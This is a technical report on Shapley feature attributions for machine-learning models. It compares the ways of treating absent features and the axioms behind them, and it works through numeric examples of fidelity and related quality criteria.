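# Measuring the quality of Shapley feature attributions: fidelity, faithfulness, truthfulness, sparsity, contrastivity and stability

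## Shapley attributions and what it means for a feature to be absent

A Shapley feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by splitting it into one number per input feature. The model here is a function f that takes a list of features x, such as an applicant's income, age and savings, and returns one number f(x), such as a risk score. A feature gets a positive attribution if its value raised the prediction and a negative one if its value lowered it. The rule for computing these numbers comes from cooperative game theory, the part of mathematics that deals with sharing the proceeds of joint work.

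Every attribution rests on some comparison between the prediction with a feature and the prediction without it. In a linear model, f(x) = b + w1·x1 + … + wd·xd, the obvious attribution for feature i is its term in the sum, wi·xi. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that even this contains a hidden comparison. The term wi·xi is the difference the feature makes compared with a value of zero, and zero may mean nothing in particular. Most models cannot make a prediction without a feature. A credit model with twenty inputs, for example, needs twenty numbers before it returns anything, so somebody has to decide what the output would be if some were missing.

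Researchers cannot look up the correct attribution for a prediction, so they assess attributions indirectly. They check whether attributions reproduce the quantities they summarise (fidelity), track what the model's output depends on (faithfulness), agree with the data-generating process or with experts (truthfulness), concentrate on few features (sparsity), express a difference from a stated alternative (contrastivity) and stay similar under small changes (stability). Scores on most of these criteria depend heavily on the decision about how to treat missing features, so it helps to state that decision before measuring anything.

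### The formula

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. According to Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008), it has since become a central concept of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics. It is defined for a set of players and a function v that gives the worth of every subset of them. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the players are a company's employees, and v(S) is the profit on a given day when the set S of employees turns up. Under Shapley's method, employee i should receive a weighted average of the profit that i adds to each possible group of colleagues.

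To carry this over to predictions, let the features be the players. A coalition S is a subset of the features treated as present, with all the others absent. The value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in S are present, and the features together with a value function make up a game. With N for the set of all d features and |S| for the number of features in S, the Shapley attribution of feature i is

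$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when the d features are added one at a time in random order. There are d! possible orders, with |S|! ways to arrange the features in S before i and (d−|S|−1)! ways to arrange the rest after it. φi is therefore the average change in v when feature i joins. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, similarly described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With three features, the weights are 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining second, after one particular other feature, and 1/3 for joining last.

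Removing each feature once from the full input and measuring how far the output drops takes much less computation than evaluating every coalition, but it can miss features that matter. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) shows this with a model that returns 1 if either of its two features is 1. When both are 1, removing one leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough. One-at-a-time removal therefore gives both features zero, which cannot be right because the output depends on nothing else. Shapley values use all the coalitions. With both features unknown and every combination equally likely, the expected output is 3/4. With either one known to be 1, it is 1. Whichever feature joins first adds 1/4 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/8.

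An earlier version of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, from 2009, handled missing features by retraining the classifier on every subset of features. In 2010 they used a single fixed model instead and identified the resulting contributions as Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach the name most people now know it by, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They showed that six existing methods produce explanations of the same additive form, and that the Shapley formula is the only rule of that form that satisfies a short list of axioms.

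The axioms concern how to summarise a game that has already been defined. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes a wide class of explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. For Shapley attributions of single predictions, the last two are settled, but how to remove features is still open.

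### Seven ways to fill in a missing feature

Nearly all the answers in use have the same shape. The present features keep their values from x, the absent ones take values from some background distribution p, and v(S) is the expected output:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}\sim p}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The bar over S marks the absent features. Each choice of p gives a different formulation of Shapley attribution. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight formulations, which use seven background distributions because two of the eight are fixed baselines (one at zero and one at the mean).

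| Formulation | Source of the absent features' values | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | One reference input | Why does this prediction differ from the one for the reference? |
| Uniform | An even spread over each feature's range | How do these values compare with everything the features could be? |
| Marginal | A random row of the data, whatever the present features are | Why does this prediction differ from the model's average prediction? |
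| Joint-marginal | Each feature's own distribution, separately | Why does it differ from the average over unrelated feature values? |
| Conditional | The data, given the values of the present features | What does learning this feature's value reveal about the prediction? |
| Counterfactual | An altered input, found by search, with a chosen other output | What separates this input from a similar one with another outcome? |
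| Filtered | Data rows whose outputs fall in a chosen range | What separates this case from, say, the approved ones? |

Two of the names can mislead. The joint-marginal formulation discards the joint distribution, and Chen and colleagues use the clearer name "product of marginals". Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call the table's filtered formulation "filtered conditional", but it conditions on the model's output, not on the values of the present features.

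### Absent features set to a reference input

The differences are easiest to see on a model small enough to work by hand. Suppose the data have three binary features. x1 and x2 each equal 1 half the time and agree 90% of the time, so both are 1 in 45% of cases, both are 0 in another 45%, and the two mixed combinations take 5% each. x3 is an independent fair coin. The model is

f = 4·x1 + 2·x1·x3

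and makes no use of x2. The input to explain is x = (1, 1, 1), where f = 6.

The first case is the fixed baseline, with (0, 0, 0) as the reference. Both terms of the model contain x1, so any coalition without x1 is worth 0. A coalition with x1 but not x3 is worth 4, and one with both is worth 6. So x1 adds 4 if it joins before x3 and 6 if it joins after. Each happens in half of the orders, so the attribution of x1 is 5. x3 adds 2 if it joins after x1 and nothing otherwise, so its attribution is 1. x2 never adds anything. The attributions (5, 0, 1) sum to the difference between the predictions for x and for the reference.

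These attributions are all relative to the reference (0, 0, 0), and it is often hard to justify choosing one reference over another. If the reference were (1, 1, 1), every attribution would be zero. Chen and colleagues give a linear model of height, weight and gender and explain its prediction for a man. With a zero baseline, gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1. Using the mean as the reference removes this dependence on the coding, at least for linear models, but no actual case has the mean value of a binary feature.

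A second problem, which most of the other formulations share, is that the model is evaluated on combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur in the data. Such inputs are called off-manifold, the manifold being the region of input space where the data lie. For the coalition containing only x1, the model receives (1, 0, 0), and for the coalition containing only x2, it receives (0, 1, 0). Half of the eight coalitions contain exactly one of x1 and x2, and each gives the model an input where the two features differ, although they differ in only 10% of the data. Strongly related features can easily produce much worse examples, such as a pregnant man or a nineteen-year-old loan applicant with thirty years in the same job.

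This does no harm in the small example because the model doesn't use x2, so its output is the same whether or not x2 matches x1. Training on real data does little or nothing to constrain a model's outputs at such mismatched inputs, but the Shapley formula still counts those outputs. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that replacing features with a single reference value can mislead for this reason.

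### Absent features drawn from a pool of references

If no single reference is convincing, one can average the attributions over many references. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define a "random baseline" version in which the reference is drawn at random from a distribution and the attributions are the expected baseline attributions. When that distribution is the data distribution, this is the marginal formulation.

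The averaging can be done explicitly here. Only x1 and x3 affect the output, so there are four kinds of reference, each making up a quarter of the data:

- x1 = 0 and x3 = 0 gives (5, 0, 1), as before;
- x1 = 0 and x3 = 1 gives (6, 0, 0), since x1 is then the only relevant difference;
- x1 = 1 and x3 = 0 gives (0, 0, 2);
- x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 gives (0, 0, 0), because there is no difference to explain.

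The average is (2.75, 0, 0.75). These numbers sum to 3.5 instead of 6 because we are now comparing the prediction with the model's average prediction, 2.5, which is also the value of the empty coalition. The attribution of x1 drops from 5 to 2.75, even though the model and the input are unchanged, because half of the references already have x1 = 1, and x1 gets an attribution of zero against those.

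What the marginal formulation describes is the model's response to the numbers someone feeds into it. *Shapley Explanations*, a review of these methods from a causal point of view, has a good pair of questions for bringing this out. A rejected applicant might ask what would happen if she resubmitted the loan application with a higher income on the form. Only that entry changes, and the marginal formulation fits. She might instead ask what would happen if she really earned more, in which case her savings would probably grow too, and no amount of editing one field will capture that. Many authors call marginal attributions "interventional". Chen and colleagues avoid the name because it is ambiguous: the intervention is on the values inside the computer and leaves the things those values stand for alone. (Causal versions of the Shapley value do model interventions in the world, but they need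 a causal graph of the features, which practitioners seldom have.)

Drawing references from the data still produces off-manifold inputs. When x1 is present and x2 is absent, the marginal formulation takes x2 from a random row, so the two disagree half the time, compared with 10% of the time in the data. The joint-marginal formulation makes this worse because it draws each absent feature separately. If x1 and x2 are both absent, they agree in only half of its draws, compared with 90% under the marginal formulation, which takes both from the same row. The uniform formulation also discards the frequencies of feature values, so a warning flag that is set in one case out of a hundred is set in half of the draws. Štrumbelj and Kononenko chose uniform values to avoid assuming in advance which feature values matter.

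These three formulations all give (2.75, 0, 0.75) in the running example because the two features the model uses are independent fair coins. They would give different results if the model had a term in x1·x2. The average of that product is 0.45 if x1 and x2 come from the same row and 0.25 if they come from separate draws, so even the empty coalition's value would differ.

The counterfactual and filtered formulations also average over references, from a pool of inputs chosen for their outputs. To explain why the model did not return 0, the smallest change to x that brings the output to 0 is to switch off x1, which gives the counterfactual (0, 1, 1) and the attributions (6, 0, 0). To explain why the output was not 4, the smallest change is to switch off x3, and the attributions are (0, 0, 2). In a model with many features, finding such an input requires a separate optimisation, and Oliveira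 e Silva and colleagues note that the result can depend on how the search measures distance and plausibility. The search may also return an implausible input, such as (0, 1, 1), where x1 and x2 differ.

Filtering skips the search and keeps every row of the data with a suitable output. When the output is 0, x1 is 0 and x3 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the attributions are the average of (5, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 0), which is (5.5, 0, 0.5). Off-manifold inputs are more common here than under the plain marginal formulation, because x2 is 0 in 90% of the rows with output 0. For the coalition containing only x1, the formula therefore pairs x1 = 1 with x2 = 0 nine times out of ten, which is the reverse of what happens in the data.

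### Absent features drawn given the present ones

The conditional formulation averages over a pool of references that changes with the coalition. If x2 = 1 is present and x1 is absent, x1 takes its values from the cases in which x2 = 1, and in 90% of those x1 is also 1. The coalition containing only x2 is worth 0.9·4 + 0.9·0.5·2 = 4.5. Adding x3 = 1 raises the value to 0.9·6 = 5.4. The model receives each combination as often as it occurs among the matching cases in the data, so no off-manifold inputs arise.

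These are the coalition values for the formulations that matter most in what follows:

| Present features | Zero baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| x1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| x2 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| x3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| x1, x2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| x1, x3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| x2, x3 | 0 | 3 | 5.4 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The marginal and conditional columns differ in only two rows, the ones where x2 is present without x1. That is enough to change the explanation a good deal. Putting the conditional values into the formula gives:

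- x1: 1/3·(5 − 2.5) + 1/6·(5 − 4.5) + 1/6·(6 − 3) + 1/3·(6 − 5.4) ≈ 1.62
- x2: 1/3·(4.5 − 2.5) + 1/6·(5 − 5) + 1/6·(5.4 − 3) + 1/3·(6 − 6) ≈ 1.07
- x3: 1/3·(3 − 2.5) + 1/6·(6 − 5) + 1/6·(5.4 − 4.5) + 1/3·(6 − 5) ≈ 0.82

The attributions are (1.62, 1.07, 0.82), which sum to 3.5 before rounding, as the marginal ones do. But x2, which the model does not use, now ranks above x3, which it does use. This happens because x2 = 1 makes x1 = 1 more likely and so raises the expected output. When x2 joins the coalition before x1, it is credited with that increase. The credit comes out of x1's share, which falls from 2.75 to 1.62. The ranking of x2 and x3 depends on how often x1 and x2 agree. If they agreed less than 80% of the time, x3 would rank above x2, and if they always agreed, x1 and x2 would get 1.33 each.

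Sundararajan and Najmi give a more extreme case, with a model that squares one feature and ignores another. For an input where both features take a rare value that they only ever take together, the conditional formulation splits the credit evenly, giving each about 11.25. They see the same effect on real data, in a linear model that predicts diabetes progression from ten features. The model gives seven of the features zero weight, but the conditional formulation still assigns them non-zero attributions. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect or the purpose of conditioning, and the answer depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the model or the world the data came from.

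The marginal and conditional value functions agree when features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that they agree only in that case, which is slightly too strong for any particular model. A model that used x3 alone would get the same attributions either way, however closely x1 and x2 were related. But real features are rarely independent, and the choice between the two functions will usually affect the attributions for a model that uses any of the related features.

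The conditional formulation is also much harder to compute than the others. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the most direct method, which averages the model's outputs over the training rows that match x on all the present features. This works well with three binary features but fails with continuous ones, because a blood pressure recorded to enough decimal places matches no other patient's. If every value in x is unique, matching on any single feature leaves only x itself, so the first feature added receives the entire difference from the average prediction and the rest receive nothing. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model is. The usual remedies are to accept near matches or to fit a model of the feature distribution, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be or which distribution one fits.

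This difficulty has made the term "SHAP value" ambiguous. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation, then offered two simplifying assumptions to make them computable. If the features are independent, the conditional expectation equals the marginal one. If the model is also linear, the average over the background equals a single evaluation with the absent features set to their means, and the attribution of feature i is wi·(xi − E[xi]). SHAP values are therefore defined by the conditional expectation but often computed with the marginal one, and *Shapley Explanations* lists several other methods that define one value function and estimate another. An analyst given a "SHAP value" for x2 without a note of the background distribution cannot tell whether to expect 0 or 1.07.

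## What every Shapley attribution guarantees and what the value function decides

The two attributions for x2, 0 and 1.07, come from the same formula, and both satisfy the axioms that researchers usually cite to justify using Shapley values. The axioms apply to a game that is already defined, so what they imply about the model depends on the value function.

### The axioms describe a game

Shapley's theorem of 1953, in its usual statement, asks for a sharing rule with four properties:

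- efficiency: the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅);
- symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same attribution;
- dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero;
- linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Only the Shapley formula satisfies all four axioms. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which starts with simple games, where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of some group T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the 1 equally. Every game whose empty coalition is worth 0 can be written as a weighted sum of these simple games in exactly one way, so linearity determines its attributions. For example, the zero-baseline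 game is 4 times the simple game for {x1} plus 2 times the one for {x1, x3}. So x1 gets all of the 4 and half of the 2, x3 gets the other half, and x2 gets nothing because it belongs to neither group. The result is (5, 0, 1), as before.

Those two groups match the two terms of the model, but such a match is not guaranteed. In the conditional game (after subtracting the empty coalition's 2.5 from every row), the group {x2} has a weight of 2 and the group {x1, x2} a weight of −2, although no term of the model contains x2. The proof still holds there because it doesn't depend on the model. Even if the eight rows of the coalition table held random numbers, the resulting attributions would satisfy all four axioms.

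Lundberg and Lee's version of the list has three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy requires the attributions and the value of the empty coalition to sum to the prediction. This is efficiency plus the condition v(N) = f(x), which every formulation meets because the full coalition has no missing features. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes and the feature's contribution to every coalition does not shrink. A contribution is again a difference between two values of v.

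Sarpong and Commey define missingness as the property that a feature whose value equals its reference value gets an attribution of zero. With a single reference, this follows from the dummy axiom, since replacing a value with itself leaves the input unchanged. The definition is less clear with a pool of references, because there is no single value for the feature to equal. In the marginal game, for example, x1 = 1 matches half of the references, but x1 still gets 2.75.

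Local accuracy, missingness and consistency single out the Shapley formula only if symmetry is added as a separate axiom. Lundberg and Lee claimed that their three properties were enough, but Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample. Their model multiplies three binary features, each of which is almost always 0 in the data, and is applied to an input where all three are 1. Suppose we add the features in the fixed order x1, x2, x3 and credit each with the change it makes in the expected product. The expected product stays close to 0 until x3 is added, so x3 gets nearly all the credit, whereas the Shapley formula gives the three features equal shares. The fixed-order rule still satisfies all three properties.

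All of this applies to exact attributions but may not hold for estimates. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's sampling method, constrains its attributions to have the correct sum, a property called efficiency. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained amortisers, networks that output attributions in a single pass, using a penalty with a weight of 0.1 that encourages efficiency but doesn't enforce it.

### When the game lacks a property that the model has

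Each axiom has the form "if the game v has this property, the attributions have that one". Someone reading an explanation of a credit decision would like the condition to be about the model f. Sundararajan and Najmi trace much of the confusion over Shapley values to treating properties of f as properties of v, since a property of f may disappear when we construct v from it.

The dummy axiom is the most important case. A model ignores a feature if changing that feature alone never changes the output. Under the baseline formulation, adding such a feature to a coalition replaces its reference value with its actual value, which leaves the output unchanged, so the attribution is zero. The same argument works for each reference in a pool, and therefore for the average over the pool, provided every coalition uses the same pool. Every formulation in the previous section except the conditional one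 meets this condition.

Under the conditional formulation, adding x2 to the empty coalition raises its value from 2.5 to 4.5, so x2 is not a dummy player in this game. The dummy axiom still holds, but it does not apply to x2. If x1 and x2 agree with probability q, the conditional attribution of x2 is (8q − 4)/3. For the same model, that attribution is 1.07 at q = 0.9, zero at q = 0.5 and negative below q = 0.5.

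Sundararajan and Najmi give a practical example of the risk. Suppose a fairness rule forbids a model from using some feature, and the model complies. The conditional attribution of that feature may still be large, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. The same attribution might be a useful first clue for an auditor looking for permitted features that act as proxies for the forbidden one.

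Under the baseline and marginal formulations, a feature the model ignores gets zero, but a feature the model uses can also get zero. In the running example, with (1, 0, 0) as the reference, the attributions are (0, 0, 2), so x1 gets zero even though both terms of the model contain it.

Published summaries of the axioms can obscure this. Sarpong and Commey compare attribution methods against nine axioms in a matrix that distinguishes axioms that hold outright from those that hold under conditions. Exact Shapley values are marked as satisfying eight outright, including a version of dummy about the model, which requires that a feature get zero if f does not depend on it. But they justify that mark with the dummy axiom for games. The mark is correct for baseline and marginal attributions but not for conditional ones. The next table separates the formulations for five properties of this kind.

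| Property of the model and its attributions | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the model ignores a feature, the feature gets zero | Yes | Yes | Guaranteed only for independent features |
| If the model is a sum of two models, the attributions add up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If the model treats two features alike and their values are equal, so are their attributions | If their reference values are equal | If the data distribution treats them alike | If the data distribution treats them alike |
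| If the output never falls as a feature rises, neither does the feature's attribution | Yes | Yes | Guaranteed only for independent features |
| If the model is continuous, so are the attributions | Yes | Yes | Guaranteed only for independent features |

Two features that play the same role in a model can receive different attributions without violating symmetry. Suppose a model adds two binary warning flags, both equal to 1 in the input. If one flag is 1 in half of the data and the other in one row out of a hundred, their marginal attributions are 0.5 and 0.99. The difference comes entirely from the background distribution.

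Conditional attributions are linear as long as the features and the data stay the same, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The table differs here from Sundararajan and Najmi, who list linearity among the properties that the conditional formulation lacks. Their example adds the model x to the previous section's model, y², for an input where both features are 5. Each feature gets 13.25 in the combined model. They compare this with the 22.5 that y gets for y² alone, but they compute 22.5 in a game where y is the only player. If both features are players in every game, each gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25.

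Linearity fails when the model's output selects the background data. In the running example, the filtered formulation restricts references to rows where the output is 0, and the full model's attributions are (5.5, 0, 0.5). When we explain the model's two terms separately, 4·x1 gets (4, 0, 0) and 2·x1·x3 gets (1, 0, 1), which sum to (5, 0, 1). The results differ because 2·x1·x3 is also 0 when x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, so its reference pool contains rows that the full model's pool does not. Anyone who explains an ensemble by averaging the filtered attributions of its members would have the same problem.

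Conditional attributions also violate monotonicity: a feature's attribution can fall when raising the feature increases the prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model 100·x + y, with data in which (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common and (0, 0) never occurs. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 increases the prediction from 100 to 101, but the conditional attribution of y falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y = 0 occurs only alongside x = 1 in these data, so knowing that y is 0 implies a high prediction. A reader who took the attributions to describe the model would wrongly conclude that larger values of y lower the output.

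Implementation invariance, one of the axioms in Sarpong and Commey's matrix, holds for every value function described so far. It requires two models that compute the same function to get the same attributions, and they do because v uses only the model's outputs. Deep SHAP, an approximation that applies Shapley values layer by layer through a neural network, lacks this property. Sundararajan and Najmi show that for x1·x2·x3, with all features at 1 and a baseline of zeros, Deep SHAP gives x3 an attribution of 1/2 if the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, and 1/4 if it multiplies x2 and x3 first.

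This invariance requires the two models to agree on every possible input, including inputs that never occur. If x1 and x2 always agreed in the data, the running example's model and a copy with x2 in place of x1 would give the same output for every real case. The marginal formulation gives (2.75, 0, 0.75) for the original and (0, 2.75, 0.75) for the copy, while the conditional formulation gives (1.33, 1.33, 0.83) for both. The conditional formulation depends only on what the model does with inputs that actually occur, which is a form of invariance the marginal formulation lacks. Someone who considers off-manifold behaviour irrelevant could reasonably want this more than the dummy property.

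### Continuity in the input

People tend to assume that two nearly identical applicants will get nearly identical explanations. The weakest mathematical form of this is continuity, which means that the attributions don't jump suddenly as the input changes. An attribution is a weighted sum of finitely many coalition values, so it is continuous whenever all of those values are. Sarpong and Commey therefore mark continuity as conditional for exact Shapley values. The condition is that v is continuous in the input, and again this may not follow from the continuity of the model.

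For the baseline and marginal formulations, a continuous model is enough to make attributions change continuously with the input. It isn't enough for the conditional formulation, at least when attributions are computed directly by averaging over matching training rows. In Sundararajan and Najmi's linear diabetes model, a tiny amount of noise in the data would remove every exact match and so give body mass index, with a coefficient of 399, the same attribution as sex, with a coefficient of zero. Accepting near matches reduces the problem, but patients still enter or leave the matching group abruptly as the input changes. A counterfactual search can also jump between two solutions that are about equally close.

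No formulation can be expected to remove jumps that are in the model itself. The output of a decision tree ensemble is constant between split points, so attributions computed exactly from it are piecewise constant too, as Sarpong and Commey observe for TreeSHAP, a fast exact method for trees. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues explained both a logistic regression and a tree ensemble on each of their datasets, so the same value function could produce smooth attributions for one model and jumps for the other. Their amortisers were neural networks of a kind that varies continuously with numerical inputs and can only approximate a jump. Continuity is a weak guarantee, because a continuous attribution can still change very steeply. Lipschitz stability is stronger because it puts a fixed limit on how much the attributions can change per unit of change in the input.

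### Where the wider quality criteria come from

These axioms don't address whether an explanation is short, agrees with expert knowledge or is computed quickly enough to be useful. To assess these qualities, researchers use longer lists of criteria, mostly collected from the literature rather than derived from a theory.

The six criteria in this report trace back to Canha's 2022 thesis, *Building a Benchmark Framework for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, which reviewed how researchers evaluate explanations and found 60 properties. Canha merged them into ten: representativeness, structure and speed (counted as one), selectivity, contrastivity, interactivity, fidelity, faithfulness, truthfulness, stability and uncertainty. In 2025, Canha and three co-authors published a survey on the same subject, *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods*. Oliveira e Silva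 and colleagues draw on that survey for their own list, which has eleven entries because it counts speed separately.

Other reviewers have sorted the same literature quite differently. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared the mathematical formulas behind the properties' names and found that almost all of them fit into four groups: robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity. Homogeneity, which has no entry of its own in Canha's ten, means that explanations are equally good for different inputs, and especially for different groups of people. None of the four groups is named for truthfulness or contrastivity. The VXAI review covered 362 publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups.

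Papers use the names of these properties inconsistently. Subhash and colleagues note that what one paper calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity. They also treat fidelity and faithfulness as the same property, whereas Canha insists on separating them. Canha applies fidelity to explanations that use a simpler substitute model, and defines it as how well the substitute reproduces the original model's predictions. A substitute could reproduce them perfectly and still misrepresent how the original works. For example, when x1 and x2 always agree, the copied model above matches the original on every real case but uses a different feature.

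Because these definitions differ, a fidelity score means little without its formula, and studies reach conclusions that look contradictory. Canha states that nobody can calculate a fidelity score for Shapley values, while Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report fidelity measurements for eight versions of them. Both are right under their own definitions. Canha was looking for a substitute model whose predictions could be checked against the original's, and the later study measured how closely an amortiser's output matched attributions from a slower, more accurate estimator.

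### Which criteria depend on the value function

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues divide their eleven properties into two groups. They hold that representativeness, structure, interactivity, uncertainty and speed are the same for all Shapley formulations and so cannot help anyone choose between them. The other six, which they measure, depend on the value function: selectivity, contrastivity, fidelity, faithfulness, truthfulness and stability. This division fits their experiment but is too simple as a general claim about Shapley attributions, because several properties in the first group were constant only because of how the experiment was designed.

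Structure is the strongest candidate for a property that every Shapley attribution guarantees. Whatever v is, the output is one number per feature, and the numbers add up to a known total. Fidelity concerns how well such sums describe the coalitions between the empty set and the full set. Representativeness, which covers what an explanation applies to and what it needs, is a nearly as strong candidate. Every formulation explains single predictions and can work with any model. But Canha also asks whether a method needs access to the training data, and here the formulations differ. A baseline of zeros needs no data, the marginal formulation needs a sample of rows, and the conditional one needs some estimate of how the features depend on each other.

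Speed was equal in the study because every amortiser produced its attributions in a single pass, though the amortisers took different amounts of computation to train. Without amortisers, the value function has a large effect on speed. A fixed baseline takes one model evaluation per coalition, and a background sample of 100 rows, the size used in the study, takes 100. For one of the study's credit datasets, which has 22 features, a single exact explanation takes about 4 million evaluations with a fixed baseline and about 400 million with the background sample. Sampling the coalitions reduces both totals but doesn't change their ratio.

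The researchers also held interactivity constant by giving everyone the same interface. A different interface could include controls available in only some formulations. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest setting the baseline to the applicant's own values for features the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that all the credit goes to features the applicant can change. A user could adjust such a baseline directly, or set the range of outputs in the filtered formulation. The marginal formulation has no comparable setting unless the user is allowed to replace the background data.

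Uncertainty is the hardest property to call constant across value functions, because the value function determines how much the references differ, and so how far an estimate from a finite sample of them can be off. The argument for calling it constant is that it reflects randomness in the model or the estimator, not the meaning of an absent feature. In the running example, the attribution of x1 is 5, 6, 0 or 0 depending on which of the four kinds of reference we use. With 100 random rows, its marginal attribution of 2.75 has a standard error of about 0.28. Under the filtered formulation, where the references all have output 0, each result is 5 or 6 and the standard error is 0.05. With a single fixed baseline there is no sampling error. If the conditional formulation relies on matching rows, it has fewer rows to average over, since only about 50 of the 100 would have x2 = 1 and about 25 would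 have x2 = x3 = 1.

The other six properties depend on the value function, but rarely on it alone. Canha found that the length of an explanation depended mostly on the model, the data and the type of output. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the interface showed only the four features with the largest attributions, so analysts saw a short explanation however widely a formulation had spread the credit. The value function cannot change one part of fidelity, the match between the attributions' total and the prediction, and another part depends on the estimator. For stability, the authors expect formulations that account for correlated features to give smoother attributions, although the conditional formulation was among the more sensitive in their own measurements.

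| Property | What fixes it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | The Shapley framework, except for data needs | Every formulation explains single predictions of any model, but some need more data than others |
| Structure | The mathematics | The output is always one number per feature, with a known total |
| Interactivity | The interface and the value function | A user can adjust a baseline or an output range only if the formulation has one |
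| Uncertainty | The background data, the estimator and the model | More varied references give a larger sampling error |
| Speed | The estimator and the value function | Amortisers equalise the time per explanation; otherwise larger backgrounds and searches take longer |
| Selectivity | The value function, the model and the input | Conditioning can spread credit to unused features, and a model may rely on few features or many |
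| Contrastivity | Mainly the value function | The references determine what the explanation compares the prediction with |
| Fidelity | The axioms, the value function and the estimator | Efficiency fixes the total; the fit to other coalitions depends on v, and the numerical error on the estimator |
| Faithfulness | The value function and the model | Conditioning can credit features that the model ignores |
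| Truthfulness | The value function and what the model has learned | Attributions can reflect relationships in the data, but a wrong model still limits them |
| Stability | The value function, the model and the estimator | Jumps can come from matching, from the model itself or from random sampling |

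## Fidelity: how well the attributions reproduce the game

Researchers use "fidelity" for three comparisons. They may compare the sum of all the attributions with the prediction, the sum over each coalition with that coalition's value, or estimated attributions with exact ones. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

Comparing the sum of the attributions with the prediction is the least informative comparison. Exact attributions always match because of efficiency, so a mismatch can only come from a bug or from an estimator that doesn't enforce efficiency. A match also isn't evidence that the attributions divide the total correctly. In the zero-baseline game, (0, 6, 0) sums to 6, as (5, 0, 1) does, but it gives all the credit to the feature that the model ignores.

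### The regression behind the Shapley formula

Partial sums are a harder test. If the attributions described the game completely, the value of any coalition would be the value of the empty coalition plus the attributions of its members:

$$g(S)=v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$$

A game with d features has 2^d coalitions, and d attributions can rarely match all of them. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, build on the fact that Shapley values are the best compromise in a particular sense. They solve a weighted least-squares problem over the coalitions between the empty one and the full one:

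$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subsetneq N}\pi(S)\,\bigl[v(S)-g(S)\bigr]^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(N)=v(N)$$

$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The weight π(S) is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must be exact there. This requirement is the efficiency constraint. If every coalition had the same finite weight and there were no constraint, the solution would be the Banzhaf values, another rule from cooperative game theory. In the conditional game, these sum to 3.6 instead of 3.5.

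The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With 22 features, a coalition of one feature has about 185,000 times the weight of a coalition of eleven. There are far more coalitions of eleven, but their total weight is still only about a sixth of the total for single-feature coalitions.

A weighted R² measures how good the compromise is:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\pi(S)\,[v(S)-g(S)]^2}{\sum_S\pi(S)\,[v(S)-\bar v]^2}$$

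Both sums run over the intermediate coalitions, and v̄ is the weighted mean of their values. An R² of 1 means that the attributions reproduce every coalition's value exactly. With three features, all six intermediate coalitions have the same weight, 1/3, so the running example needs only ordinary sums of squares. Each cell below gives the coalition's value v(S), followed by the partial sum g(S).

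| Present features | Zero baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 / 5 | 5 / 5.25 | 5 / 4.12 |
| x2 | 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 4.5 / 3.57 |
| x3 | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3.25 | 3 / 3.32 |
| x1, x2 | 4 / 5 | 5 / 5.25 | 5 / 5.18 |
| x1, x3 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 4.93 |
| x2, x3 | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3.25 | 5.4 / 4.38 |
| **R²** | **0.89** | **0.98** | **0.24** |

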